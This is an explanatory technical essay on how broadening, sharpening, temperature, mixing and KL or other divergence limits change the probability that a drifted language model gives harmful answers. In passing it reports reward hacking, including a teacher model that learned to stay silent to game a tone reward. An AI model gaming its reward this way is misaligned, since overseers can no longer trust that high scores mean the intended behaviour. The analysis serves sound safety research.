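# Which directions of drift from a base model put its safety properties at risk

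## What does it mean for a model to drift from its base?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each given the text before it, gives the probability of the whole answer. For a fixed prompt, a model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over all possible answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats a model this way. The user reads a single draw from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different answer next time.

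Developers often change a model's distribution over answers. They train the model on new examples, reward it for good answers, or keep its weights fixed and change how they sample answers. If testers found an earlier version safe, they need a fixed point of comparison to judge how much of that finding still holds. This is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here it is the model's distribution over answers.) Any departure of the current model $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ counts as drift, whatever caused it.

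The word "base" can mean a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, or a chat model that has already gone through safety training, and the difference matters for safety. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how differently the two kinds respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. The chat model Tülu 3 405B gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

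A chat model may also have learned to refuse dangerous requests, and drift can weaken this behavior. A pretrained model has no such training to lose. Korbak and colleagues note that language models tend to reproduce the offensive, biased or dishonest features of their training data, so staying close to a pretrained model is better evidence that a model's text is fluent than that it is safe.

### What there is to lose

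Suppose the reference model is a safety-trained chat model, and a user asks it for help breaking into somebody's email. The model refuses with probability 0.90, gives harmless partial help (such as advice on recovering one's own account) with probability 0.08, and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.02. These figures are invented for a running example.

Developers want the harmful answer to stay rare. They usually also want refusal to stay likely, because they built it in as a safeguard. These are separate goals. If the probability of refusal falls to 0.70 and all the lost probability goes to harmless partial help, the safeguard has weakened but the harmful answer is no more likely. Researchers usually measure the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call it the attack success rate.

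Calibration is a different sort of property that can't be measured from a single request. A model is well calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 in 100 are true. Korbak and colleagues point out that users can measure a model's uncertainty if it keeps a full distribution over answers, and that larger models' estimates are good enough to make high-stakes deployment safer. Training can damage calibration without making any answer more harmful.

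### Measuring the change

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

The entropy in the running example is 0.38 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if the model were certain of one answer, and 1.10 if the model split its probability evenly over all three answers. Broadening is drift that raises entropy, and sharpening is drift that lowers it.

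Entropy describes the whole distribution with one number, while the density ratio, $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, is computed for each answer and shows how many times as likely that answer has become. The table shows the running example after one broadening and one sharpening.

| Answer | Reference | After broadening | Density ratio | After sharpening | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
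| Harmless partial help | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Harmful answer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.38 | 0.64 | | 0.15 | |

In this table the broadening happens to be the dangerous move. Nothing in the definitions fixes that pattern, and other numbers would reverse it.

To express the whole drift as a distance, most researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio. It is not symmetric. Reverse KL takes the average over the answers of the drifted model:

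$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Forward KL takes it over the answers of the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The broadening in the table has a reverse KL of 0.089 nats and a forward KL of 0.056. The two part company much more sharply near zero. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the new model gives any probability at all to an answer that was impossible under the reference. Forward KL becomes infinite if the new model drops an answer that the reference allowed. Suppose training removes the harmful answer altogether and hands its 0.02 to refusal. Anyone would welcome that drift. Its reverse KL is a trivial 0.02 nats, and its forward KL is infinite. (Real language models never reach exact zeros, so in practice the penalty is large and finite.)

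Both belong to a family called f-divergences, each set by a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives reverse KL, and $f(t)=-\log t$ gives forward KL. Choosing $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives chi-squared, which penalizes large density ratios much more heavily. For the broadening above, chi-squared is 0.34, and the harmful answer contributes 0.32 of that. The choice of $f$ therefore determines how much the divergence increases when a rare answer becomes more likely. Researchers have built preference-training methods on several divergences in this family.

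Reverse KL also has a close tie to entropy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

A penalty on reverse KL rewards a model both for higher entropy, which means spreading probability more evenly across answers, and for giving answers that were already likely under the reference.

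### Where drift comes from

Four methods, all of which Lambert's textbook covers, account for most of the drift in the literature.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Because the examples come from a fixed dataset, SFT can pull a model towards answers that it would rarely have produced on its own.

Reinforcement learning (RL) with a KL penalty is a form of on-policy training because the model generates its own answers. It raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. The trainer subtracts from the reward $\beta$ times the reverse KL between the model and the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes drift from the reference more heavily.

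Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the density ratio of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. In the ideal case, it reaches the same distribution as RL with a KL penalty.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model, scores them and returns the best. The weights don't change, but the output distribution still drifts, because high-scoring answers reach the user more often than the model produces them.

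### Modes, mass and a trap in the vocabulary

A mode is a peak of a distribution, here an answer or a cluster of similar answers with high probability. Researchers usually call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. The difference shows when a simple model has to imitate a target with two peaks and cannot match both. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it heavily penalizes missing a peak, and the best fit stretches across both peaks and the valley between them. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so it heavily penalizes putting probability in the valley, and the best fit settles on one peak. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the forward case to pretraining, where a model that gave zero probability to any text in its corpus would incur an infinite penalty, so pretraining keeps the model's range of outputs broad.

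This rule applies less widely than its reputation suggests. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that it holds when the model is too rigid to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a two-peaked target. A flexible model that fully minimises either KL recovers both peaks, and language models are very flexible. The rule can fail even for a bell curve. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a case where minimising reverse KL spread one bell curve over both halves of a two-part target.

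There is a further trap. Papers use "forward" and "reverse" for two comparisons, one with the reference policy and one with the distribution that training aims at. For RL with a KL penalty and a reward $r$, that target is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, names it the reward-tilted reference, and shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same thing as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. One training run therefore contains a reverse KL to the reference, as a penalty, and a reverse KL to the target, as the whole objective.

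| | Comparison with the reference policy | Comparison with the training target |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the usual penalty in RL | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$, the full objective of RL with that penalty |
| Forward KL | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$, a less common penalty | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$, the objective of SFT on a dataset |

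*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) defines forward and reverse KL relative to the reference policy. It recommends a forward-KL penalty because it makes the model keep rehearsing its old answers, and reports more varied solutions and less forgetting. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) follows the same convention but finds reverse KL better for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful there. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead defines the directions relative to the target when it attributes the loss of diversity in RL to reverse KL.

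GX-Chen and colleagues prove that RL with a forward-KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the penalty does not turn RL into mass-covering training. Under either penalty, the number of peaks that survive depends mostly on $\beta$ and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities. With the usual reverse-KL penalty and $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy about $10^{43}$ times likelier than the other. To avoid mixing the conventions, "forward KL" and "reverse KL" without further qualification will mean the comparison with the reference policy from here on.

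### The assumption under test

The common intuition is that sharpening is dangerous and broadening is harmless, or nearly so. Few people defend it in such a simple form. It seems to combine several worries that different authors hold for different reasons.

One form of drift is mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on a few outputs. Korbak and colleagues show that plain reward maximisation leads to this because, if one answer has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives it all the probability. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A KL penalty prevents complete collapse, though *SAGE* (2026) argues that it still shifts probability towards answers that were already likely and suppresses those the reference model considered unlikely.

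The best-known description of the phenomenon is janus's forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. When asked whether bugs are real, the model gave almost the same reply every time, often with more than 99 per cent confidence in each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it heavily favoured 97. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, made its output incoherent before making it varied. The post first attributed this behaviour to RL from human feedback, but a later correction withdrew the claim because the model had not been trained that way. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that some models trained with human feedback have higher entropy than their base models. In the original post, janus also remarked that the collapsed behaviour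 looked more like that of a goal-directed agent than that of a simulator of text, but did not know what this meant. The post is therefore good evidence that the model's output distribution had sharpened, but fairly weak evidence that such sharpening is dangerous.

The link to danger is closer in reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes RL converging on a small, low-entropy region of outputs that scores well, while every measure of individual answers looks healthy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced something similar by training a model to play a teacher and rewarding it when the student's replies had a positive tone. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher settled on saying nothing, because an empty reply from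 the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward. In pairwise comparisons, an automated judge found the original model less predictable 96 per cent of the time and better 89 per cent of the time. Here the drift both sharpened the model's outputs and made them worse, though they became worse because the reward was flawed.

The remaining motive is the idea that an uncertain model is cautious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system that ignores competing explanations will make wrong and overconfident predictions, which are more likely to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) identifies confident falsehoods as a failure to guard against and proposes withholding predictions when uncertainty is large.

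This is sensible, but it concerns uncertainty over facts, and the caution comes from a rule to withhold an answer when uncertain. An ordinary chat model has no such rule. When its distribution over answers broadens, it still draws an answer, possibly one that the reference almost never gave. Cohen and colleagues make a related objection. They argue that a model imitating trusted people from limited data must leave some probability on actions those people would never take, and RL can then find and amplify those actions. Their remedy, so far only theoretical, gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people gives it. Uncertainty makes this design safer because the remaining probability goes to asking for help.

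### How much depends on staying close

All these worries concern the direction of drift. Another view, raised in the LessWrong forum question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, emphasises distance. In the question's opening thought experiment, a device that grants wishes by any available route is asked to get somebody's mother out of a burning building, and it blows the building up. The questioner suggests that failures like this were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models, perhaps partly because of the training methods. REINFORCE, from 1992, put no limit on how far an update could move the policy. Trust region policy optimisation (2015) confined each update to policies close to the current one in KL divergence, proximal policy optimisation (2017) got a similar effect by clipping probability ratios, and group relative policy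 optimisation (2024) added a penalty for distance from a reference model. A model that can only shift probability a little at a time should rarely jump to a bizarre plan, even a well-rewarded one. The questioner calls their own takeaways uninformed and asks whether the trend will last.

The practice of keeping a model close to its base has lasted only in part. Most of the methods on that list limit the distance from the previous version of the model, and many small steps can add up to a large change. Only the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model ties a model to its base, and Lambert reports that recent recipes for training agents drop it. GLM-5 did so to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use no reference policy at all. In TMax, a recipe from Lambert's own group, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version leaves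 it out. These developers now worry more about drift from the model that generated the training samples. But Lambert adds that on-policy training tends to stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty.

It is also unclear how much staying close to the base model protects safety. The questioner concedes that the distribution of outcomes should be held steady, whereas these methods hold steady the distribution of actions. A commenter goes further, arguing that the KL term works mostly from sentence to sentence and keeps the text from turning into gibberish, but that a model can still write long, beautiful paragraphs that end in blatant reward hacking. The running example supports the commenter's view. Its broadening amounts to 0.09 nats of reverse KL, compared with the 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed their silent teacher over a whole conversation, yet it makes the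 harmful answer five times as likely.

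## Does flattening or sharpening a distribution make harm more likely?

The broadening in the running example made the harmful answer five times as likely, but its numbers were hand-picked. A fairer test needs an operation that flattens or sharpens any distribution by one fixed rule, whichever of its answers happen to be harmful. Raising every probability to a power does this. For a distribution $p$ over answers and a number $\alpha > 0$, let

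$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{Z(\alpha)}, \qquad Z(\alpha) = \sum_y p(y)^\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the distribution doesn't change. Values above 1 sharpen it, so if one answer is ten times as likely as another, $\alpha = 2$ makes it a hundred times as likely. Values below 1 flatten it, and $\alpha = 0.5$ cuts the original ratio of ten to about three. The temperature is $1/\alpha$.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) collects the basic facts about this power family. Over a fixed list of answers, entropy never rises as $\alpha$ rises. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, all the answers that $p$ allows become equally likely, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the most likely answer takes all the probability. If $p$ has a single most likely answer, the family also broadens or sharpens $p$ to any given entropy with the least possible drift, measured by reverse KL.

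### The rate at which harm changes

Let $H$ be the set of harmful answers. Split the sum $Z(\alpha)$ into $Z_H(\alpha)$, the part from harmful answers, and $Z_S(\alpha)$, the part from all the others. The odds of harm are then $Z_H/Z_S$. By a standard lemma that Mattei and Loureiro prove, the slope of $\log Z$ equals the average of $\log p(y)$ under $p_\alpha$. Applying the lemma to each part separately gives the slope of the log-odds of harm, and converting log-odds back into a probability gives

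$$\frac{dP_\alpha(H)}{d\alpha} = P_\alpha(H)\,\bigl(1-P_\alpha(H)\bigr)\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p(y) \mid y \in H] - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p(y) \mid y \notin H]\Bigr)$$

The factor in front is never negative, so the sign depends only on the gap in the last bracket. Sharpening makes harm more likely if the harmful answers have a higher mean log-probability than the others, and less likely if they have a lower one. Flattening does the opposite.

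If a model already refuses reliably, sharpening its distribution makes harm less likely and flattening makes it more likely, contrary to the common intuition. In the running example (refusal 0.90, harmless partial help 0.08, harmful answer 0.02), the harmful answer has a log-probability of −3.91, the others average −0.30, and the slope of the harm probability at $\alpha = 1$ is −0.07. Sharpening slightly to $\alpha = 1.1$ lowers that probability from 2 to 1.4 per cent. At $\alpha = 2$, the three squared probabilities are 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, and harm falls to about 0.05 per cent. Flattening to $\alpha = 0.5$ raises it to about 10 per cent.

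If the refusal and the harmful answer swap probabilities, harm starts at 90 per cent. Sharpening raises it to about 99 per cent, and flattening lowers it to about 69 per cent. The intuition is right in this case, but the flattened model is still too harmful to deploy. Even complete flattening would leave harm at one third, because one of the three answers is harmful.

When harm is close to certain, the factor $P(H)(1-P(H))$ is close to zero and flattening achieves very little. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, describe a training setup where this matters. The method they criticise, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several sampled answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. If every sample is unsafe, all get the same reward and the comparison gives no direction. That leaves a KL penalty with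 weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda_H$. The best policy over the answers within reach is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\alpha$, suitably normalised, with

$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

This is always below 1, so training flattens the distribution. But if all the answers within reach are unsafe, flattening only makes the model's unsafe answers more varied.

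### One likely text against many unlikely ones

Treating refusal as a single answer hides something important. A real model can refuse in thousands of wordings, and the power acts on each wording separately. At $\alpha = 1$ the gap in the formula splits into

$$\log\frac{P(H)}{1-P(H)} + \text{entropy among the other answers} - \text{entropy among the harmful answers}$$

The first term reflects how common harm is, and the other two reflect how many different texts the probability of harmful and harmless outputs is spread over. Sharpening can therefore make a rare harm more likely if the harm always takes the same form while the harmless answers vary.

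Suppose the only harmful answer has probability 0.02, and 98 harmless answers have probability 0.01 each. Harm is as rare as before, but the harmful answer is now the most likely one.

| Starting distribution | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, harm rare | 10% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Refusal and harmful answer exchanged | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| One harmful text, 98 less likely harmless texts | 1.4% | 2% | 3.9% |

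In the last case harm reaches 14 per cent at $\alpha = 4$ and 91 per cent at $\alpha = 10$. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mechanism to improve answers to mathematics problems. A model can give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still usually get the problem wrong, because the wrong answers together have a higher total probability. Sharpening makes the correct answer more likely for the same reason that it makes the harmful text more likely here.

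*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gives some evidence about which case describes real refusals. Three older models in its comparison mostly refused without giving a reason, often in near-template wording. GPT-4o did so 92 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 77 per cent. Most of the other models gave ethical reasons. A template concentrates refusal in a few likely texts, which sharpening would protect, whereas reasoned refusals probably spread over many more. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the study classified kinds of refusal and did not measure the probability of each text.

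Sharpening whole answers also favours short ones, because each further token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained models to produce the answers that were most probable under their base models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on a mathematics test peaked at 63.5 per cent, then fell to 19.6 as training continued. When the training calculation used a fixed length instead, the final score was 60.0. This bias would favour a one-line refusal over a long set of harmful instructions, but it would also favour a one-line harmful reply over a careful explanation of why not to do something.

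Flattening has a similar problem, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. Add to the running example a million nonsense texts with probability $10^{-12}$ each, a millionth in total. At $\alpha = 0.5$, nonsense takes 42 per cent of the probability, and harm is 6 per cent, compared with 10 without the nonsense. At $\alpha = 0.25$, nonsense takes 99.8 per cent and harm falls to 0.04. So harm first rises as the distribution flattens, then almost vanishes along with everything useful. In the formula, nonsense belongs to the "other answers", and harm starts to fall once nonsense dominates them and pulls their mean log-probability below that of the harmful answer. A very hot model would pass a test that counted only harmful answers, as a broken model would, because almost all its output is nonsense.

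### Temperature acts on one token at a time

The calculations so far apply the power to whole answers. A deployed model's temperature setting instead applies the power to each next-token distribution and renormalises at every step, which takes less computation. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call this "myopic", and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that it does not sample from the power distribution over whole answers. Whole-answer sharpening favours an opening that leads to a few likely texts, whereas token-level sharpening favours one whose continuations have a high total probability, even if each of them is unlikely. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give an example in which an opening with uncertain continuations starts with probability 0.40. At $\alpha = 2$, its probability falls to 0.213 under whole-answer sharpening, but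 only to 0.308 under the matching temperature.

Sharpening whole answers and lowering the temperature can have opposite effects on safety. With one harmful text and 98 harmless ones, whole-answer sharpening at $\alpha = 2$ raises harm from 2 per cent to 3.9 per cent. If the first token settles which kind of answer follows, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts harm to 0.04 per cent, because it sharpens the first-token probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98 before the harmless answers have branched. The result can be different again if all the answers begin alike and branch later.

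Lowering the temperature can even raise entropy when it is measured over whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a two-token model that has two almost equally likely openings. The slightly likelier opening has two almost equally likely continuations, while the other has one that is almost certain. Over part of the temperature range, cooling the model raises the entropy of the whole text because it makes the first opening more likely. The rise is small, but it means that drift towards a higher temperature is not always drift towards a broader distribution.

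Whole-answer sharpening is hard to carry out exactly. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that practical samplers do not accurately sample from the power distribution at realistic computing budgets. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained models towards $\alpha = 4$, but measured sharpening in the next-token probabilities that corresponded to exponents between 1.19 and 2.02. The $\alpha = 2$ column of the table is therefore near the top of what this training achieved, and the figures at $\alpha = 10$ are well beyond it.

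### Small changes add up over a long answer

Suppose that at every step a model gives one wrong token a probability of 0.0001. In a 1,000-token answer, the chance of picking it at least once is about 10 per cent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.33 makes the wrong token ten times as likely at each step. Its probability per step is still only 0.001, but the chance of picking it at least once in the answer rises to 63 per cent.

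This calculation treats the slips as independent, which is probably too optimistic. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) argues that one improper token makes further mistakes more likely, because the model continues from its own error. In its simulation, the share of improper tokens stays low up to a certain temperature and then rises quickly.

*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows where the extra probability goes in real models. Deployed systems usually cut off the least likely tokens before drawing one. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, here 90 per cent. At temperature 1, it kept a median of 2 tokens per step. At temperature 2, the distribution was so flat that reaching 90 per cent took about 90,000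 tokens, most of the vocabulary. When models wrote 16,000 tokens of fiction under this rule, the text was incoherent from the first paragraph. Coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B solved none of 100 software problems.

A different rule, top-nσ, keeps only tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the best one. Changing the temperature scales the gaps between scores and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the set of permitted tokens stays the same. Under this rule, the stories at temperature 2 were about as good as at temperature 1, and the same agents solved 51 of the 100 problems. Since the two rules used the same model and temperature, the text was ruined by letting probability reach the huge tail of poor tokens, while flattening among a few good candidates did little damage. Safety similarly depends on whether the few tokens the rule keeps include a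 harmful continuation, which varies with the model and the prompt.

### Averaging distributions and multiplying them

Mixing a model with a safer one is another way to change its distribution. The simplest mixture picks one of the two models at random for each request and returns its answer. If it picks $p$ with probability $w$ and $q$ otherwise, then

$$P_{\text{mix}}(H) = w\,p(H) + (1-w)\,q(H)$$

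An even mixture of the original running example and its exchanged version has a harm probability of 46 per cent, halfway between 2 and 90. Its entropy is 0.92 nats, compared with 0.38 for either model alone, so this broadening makes harm much more likely than under the safe model and much less likely than under the unsafe one. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, note that an average of two probabilities always lies between them, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that it depends only on the probability each source assigns to that outcome. The mixture's harm probability is therefore unaffected by how either model divides its probability among harmless answers.

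Multiplication loses that property. The usual version takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. Two experts each check a different bed, find nothing, and give the third bed a probability of 49.98 per cent. After rescaling, the geometric mean for that bed is 94.6 per cent. This increase is sensible when each expert has ruled something out, but much less desirable when the answer that gains probability is harmful.

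Suppose two models refuse the same request in different words. The first gives its own refusal a probability of 0.979, the other model's refusal 0.001 and the harmful answer 0.02. The second swaps the two refusal probabilities. Each model is harmful 2 per cent of the time, and so is their average. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, their geometric mean is harmful 24 per cent of the time, their product 17 per cent, and the smaller of the two probabilities for each answer 91 per cent. Harm rises because each model gives the other's refusal a low probability, so these three methods reduce the refusals more than the harmful answer.

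*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves that this last rule can multiply the probability of any event by at most 1 divided by the overlap, which is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap here is 0.022, so the limit is a factor of about 45, and the example reaches it. The paper also shows that multiplication can remove copyrighted text. If each of two models reproduces a different copyrighted text half the time, and neither ever produces the other's, both the minimum and the geometric mean remove the two texts completely, while an average would keep each at 25 per cent. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a sampler that gives similar protection against a single unsafe model by abstaining when the models agree too little.

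Training is also closer to multiplying distributions than to averaging them. The target of RL with a KL penalty is the reference distribution times an exponential of the reward. Suppose the reward in the running example penalises refusal just enough to halve its weight, and is zero for the other two answers, including the harmful one. After the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the probability of the harmful answer rises from 2 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

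## Which distance limits keep rare harmful outputs rare?

Deployed models usually start from a harm rate well below the 2 per cent of the running example, but they answer far more requests than any test contains. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a billion harmful requests would still produce 100,000 harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same point about systems that people query billions of times a day. A developer who limits drift from a reference policy therefore needs to know the highest probability of harm that a new policy could reach within the limit, given that the reference policy produces harm with probability $\varepsilon$.

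### Harm or not

Only one distinction between answers matters here, so the whole distribution reduces to two outcomes, harm and everything else. Let $p$ be the new probability of harm. The cheapest way to get from $\varepsilon$ to $p$ is to multiply the probability of every harmful answer by $p/\varepsilon$ and that of every other answer by $(1-p)/(1-\varepsilon)$. Because $f$ is convex, changing some answers within a group more than others never lowers the divergence. For any f-divergence this gives

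$$\varepsilon\, f\!\left(\frac{p}{\varepsilon}\right) + (1-\varepsilon)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right) \le D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) derives this inequality and uses it to bound how often rare, large losses occur. If a developer allows a divergence of at most $B$, the worst case is the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality. The even scaling just described reaches this value, so the divergence limit alone can't guarantee a smaller $p$.

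For chi-squared the worst case has a closed form:

$$p \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{B\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove the same bound for systems that choose among answers a safety filter has let through. For reverse KL, $p$ has to satisfy

$$p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \le B$$

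and for forward KL

$$\varepsilon\log\frac{\varepsilon}{p} + (1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p} \le B$$

A cap on the density ratio gives an even simpler bound. If no answer can become more than $C$ times as likely as it was under the base model, the total probability of harmful answers can't grow by more than a factor of $C$ either, so $p \le C\varepsilon$.

The table gives the worst case for a budget of 1 under each divergence, and for a ratio cap of $e$, about 2.72.

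| Limit | Reference harm 1% | Reference harm 0.01% | Reference harm 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most e | 2.7% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | 11% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Reverse KL at most 1 nat | 36% | 16% | 9.5% |
| Forward KL at most 1 nat | 65% | 63% | 63% |

Reducing the reference model's probability of harmful output, $\varepsilon$, by a factor of 10,000 reduces the worst case by the same factor under the ratio cap and by a factor of about 100 under chi-squared. Under reverse KL the reduction is only about fourfold, because the worst case shrinks with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Under forward KL the worst case hardly changes, because for very small $\varepsilon$ it is roughly $1-e^{-B}$, which doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

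Forward KL weights each answer by its old probability, so an answer that used to be very rare adds almost nothing to the total, however likely it becomes. When harm rises from 0.01 to 63 per cent, the harmful answers contribute −0.0009 nats. The whole nat comes from the other answers, each of which has lost 63 per cent of its probability, and the total would be the same if that probability had gone to an equally rare harmless answer. Reverse KL weights each answer by its new probability, so the harmful answers do add to the total, but each unit of their probability adds only the logarithm of the density ratio. In the 16 per cent case, the harmful answers have become about 1,550 times as likely, which adds only 7.3 nats per unit of probability.

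### What a budget of 1 is worth

The budgets in the table are in different units, so equal numbers are not equally strict. For example, the policy that reaches 16 per cent harm at 1 nat of reverse KL has a chi-squared of about 240, so a chi-squared limit of 1 excludes it.

Rényi divergences allow a fairer comparison because they are all measured in nats. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) defines them by taking the logarithm of an f-divergence, suitably scaled. In the usual convention, order 1 is KL, order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. With a limit of 1 nat each and a reference harm rate of 0.01 per cent, the worst-case harm rates are 16 per cent at order 1, 1.3 per cent at order 2 and 0.03 per cent at infinite order, so the ranking is the same as before the change of units. *Robust bounds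 on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) similarly uses KL bounds for ordinary probabilities and Rényi bounds for rare events. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that Rényi limits also hold in cases of extreme reward error where KL limits can fail.

Raising the rate of harmful outputs a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1 per cent, requires a density ratio of 100 and a chi-squared of 0.98, but only 0.036 nats of reverse KL and 0.009 nats of forward KL.

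Real KL totals can be much larger than these. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the trainer computes the penalty for each token from the difference in log-probability and adds up the terms over the answer. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens. Once the reverse-KL budget reaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reference model's harm rate, the worst case is harm every time. For a harm rate of 0.01 per cent, that budget is 9.2 nats. The 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed for a whole conversation would be enough for an event with a reference probability of two in a billion to become certain.

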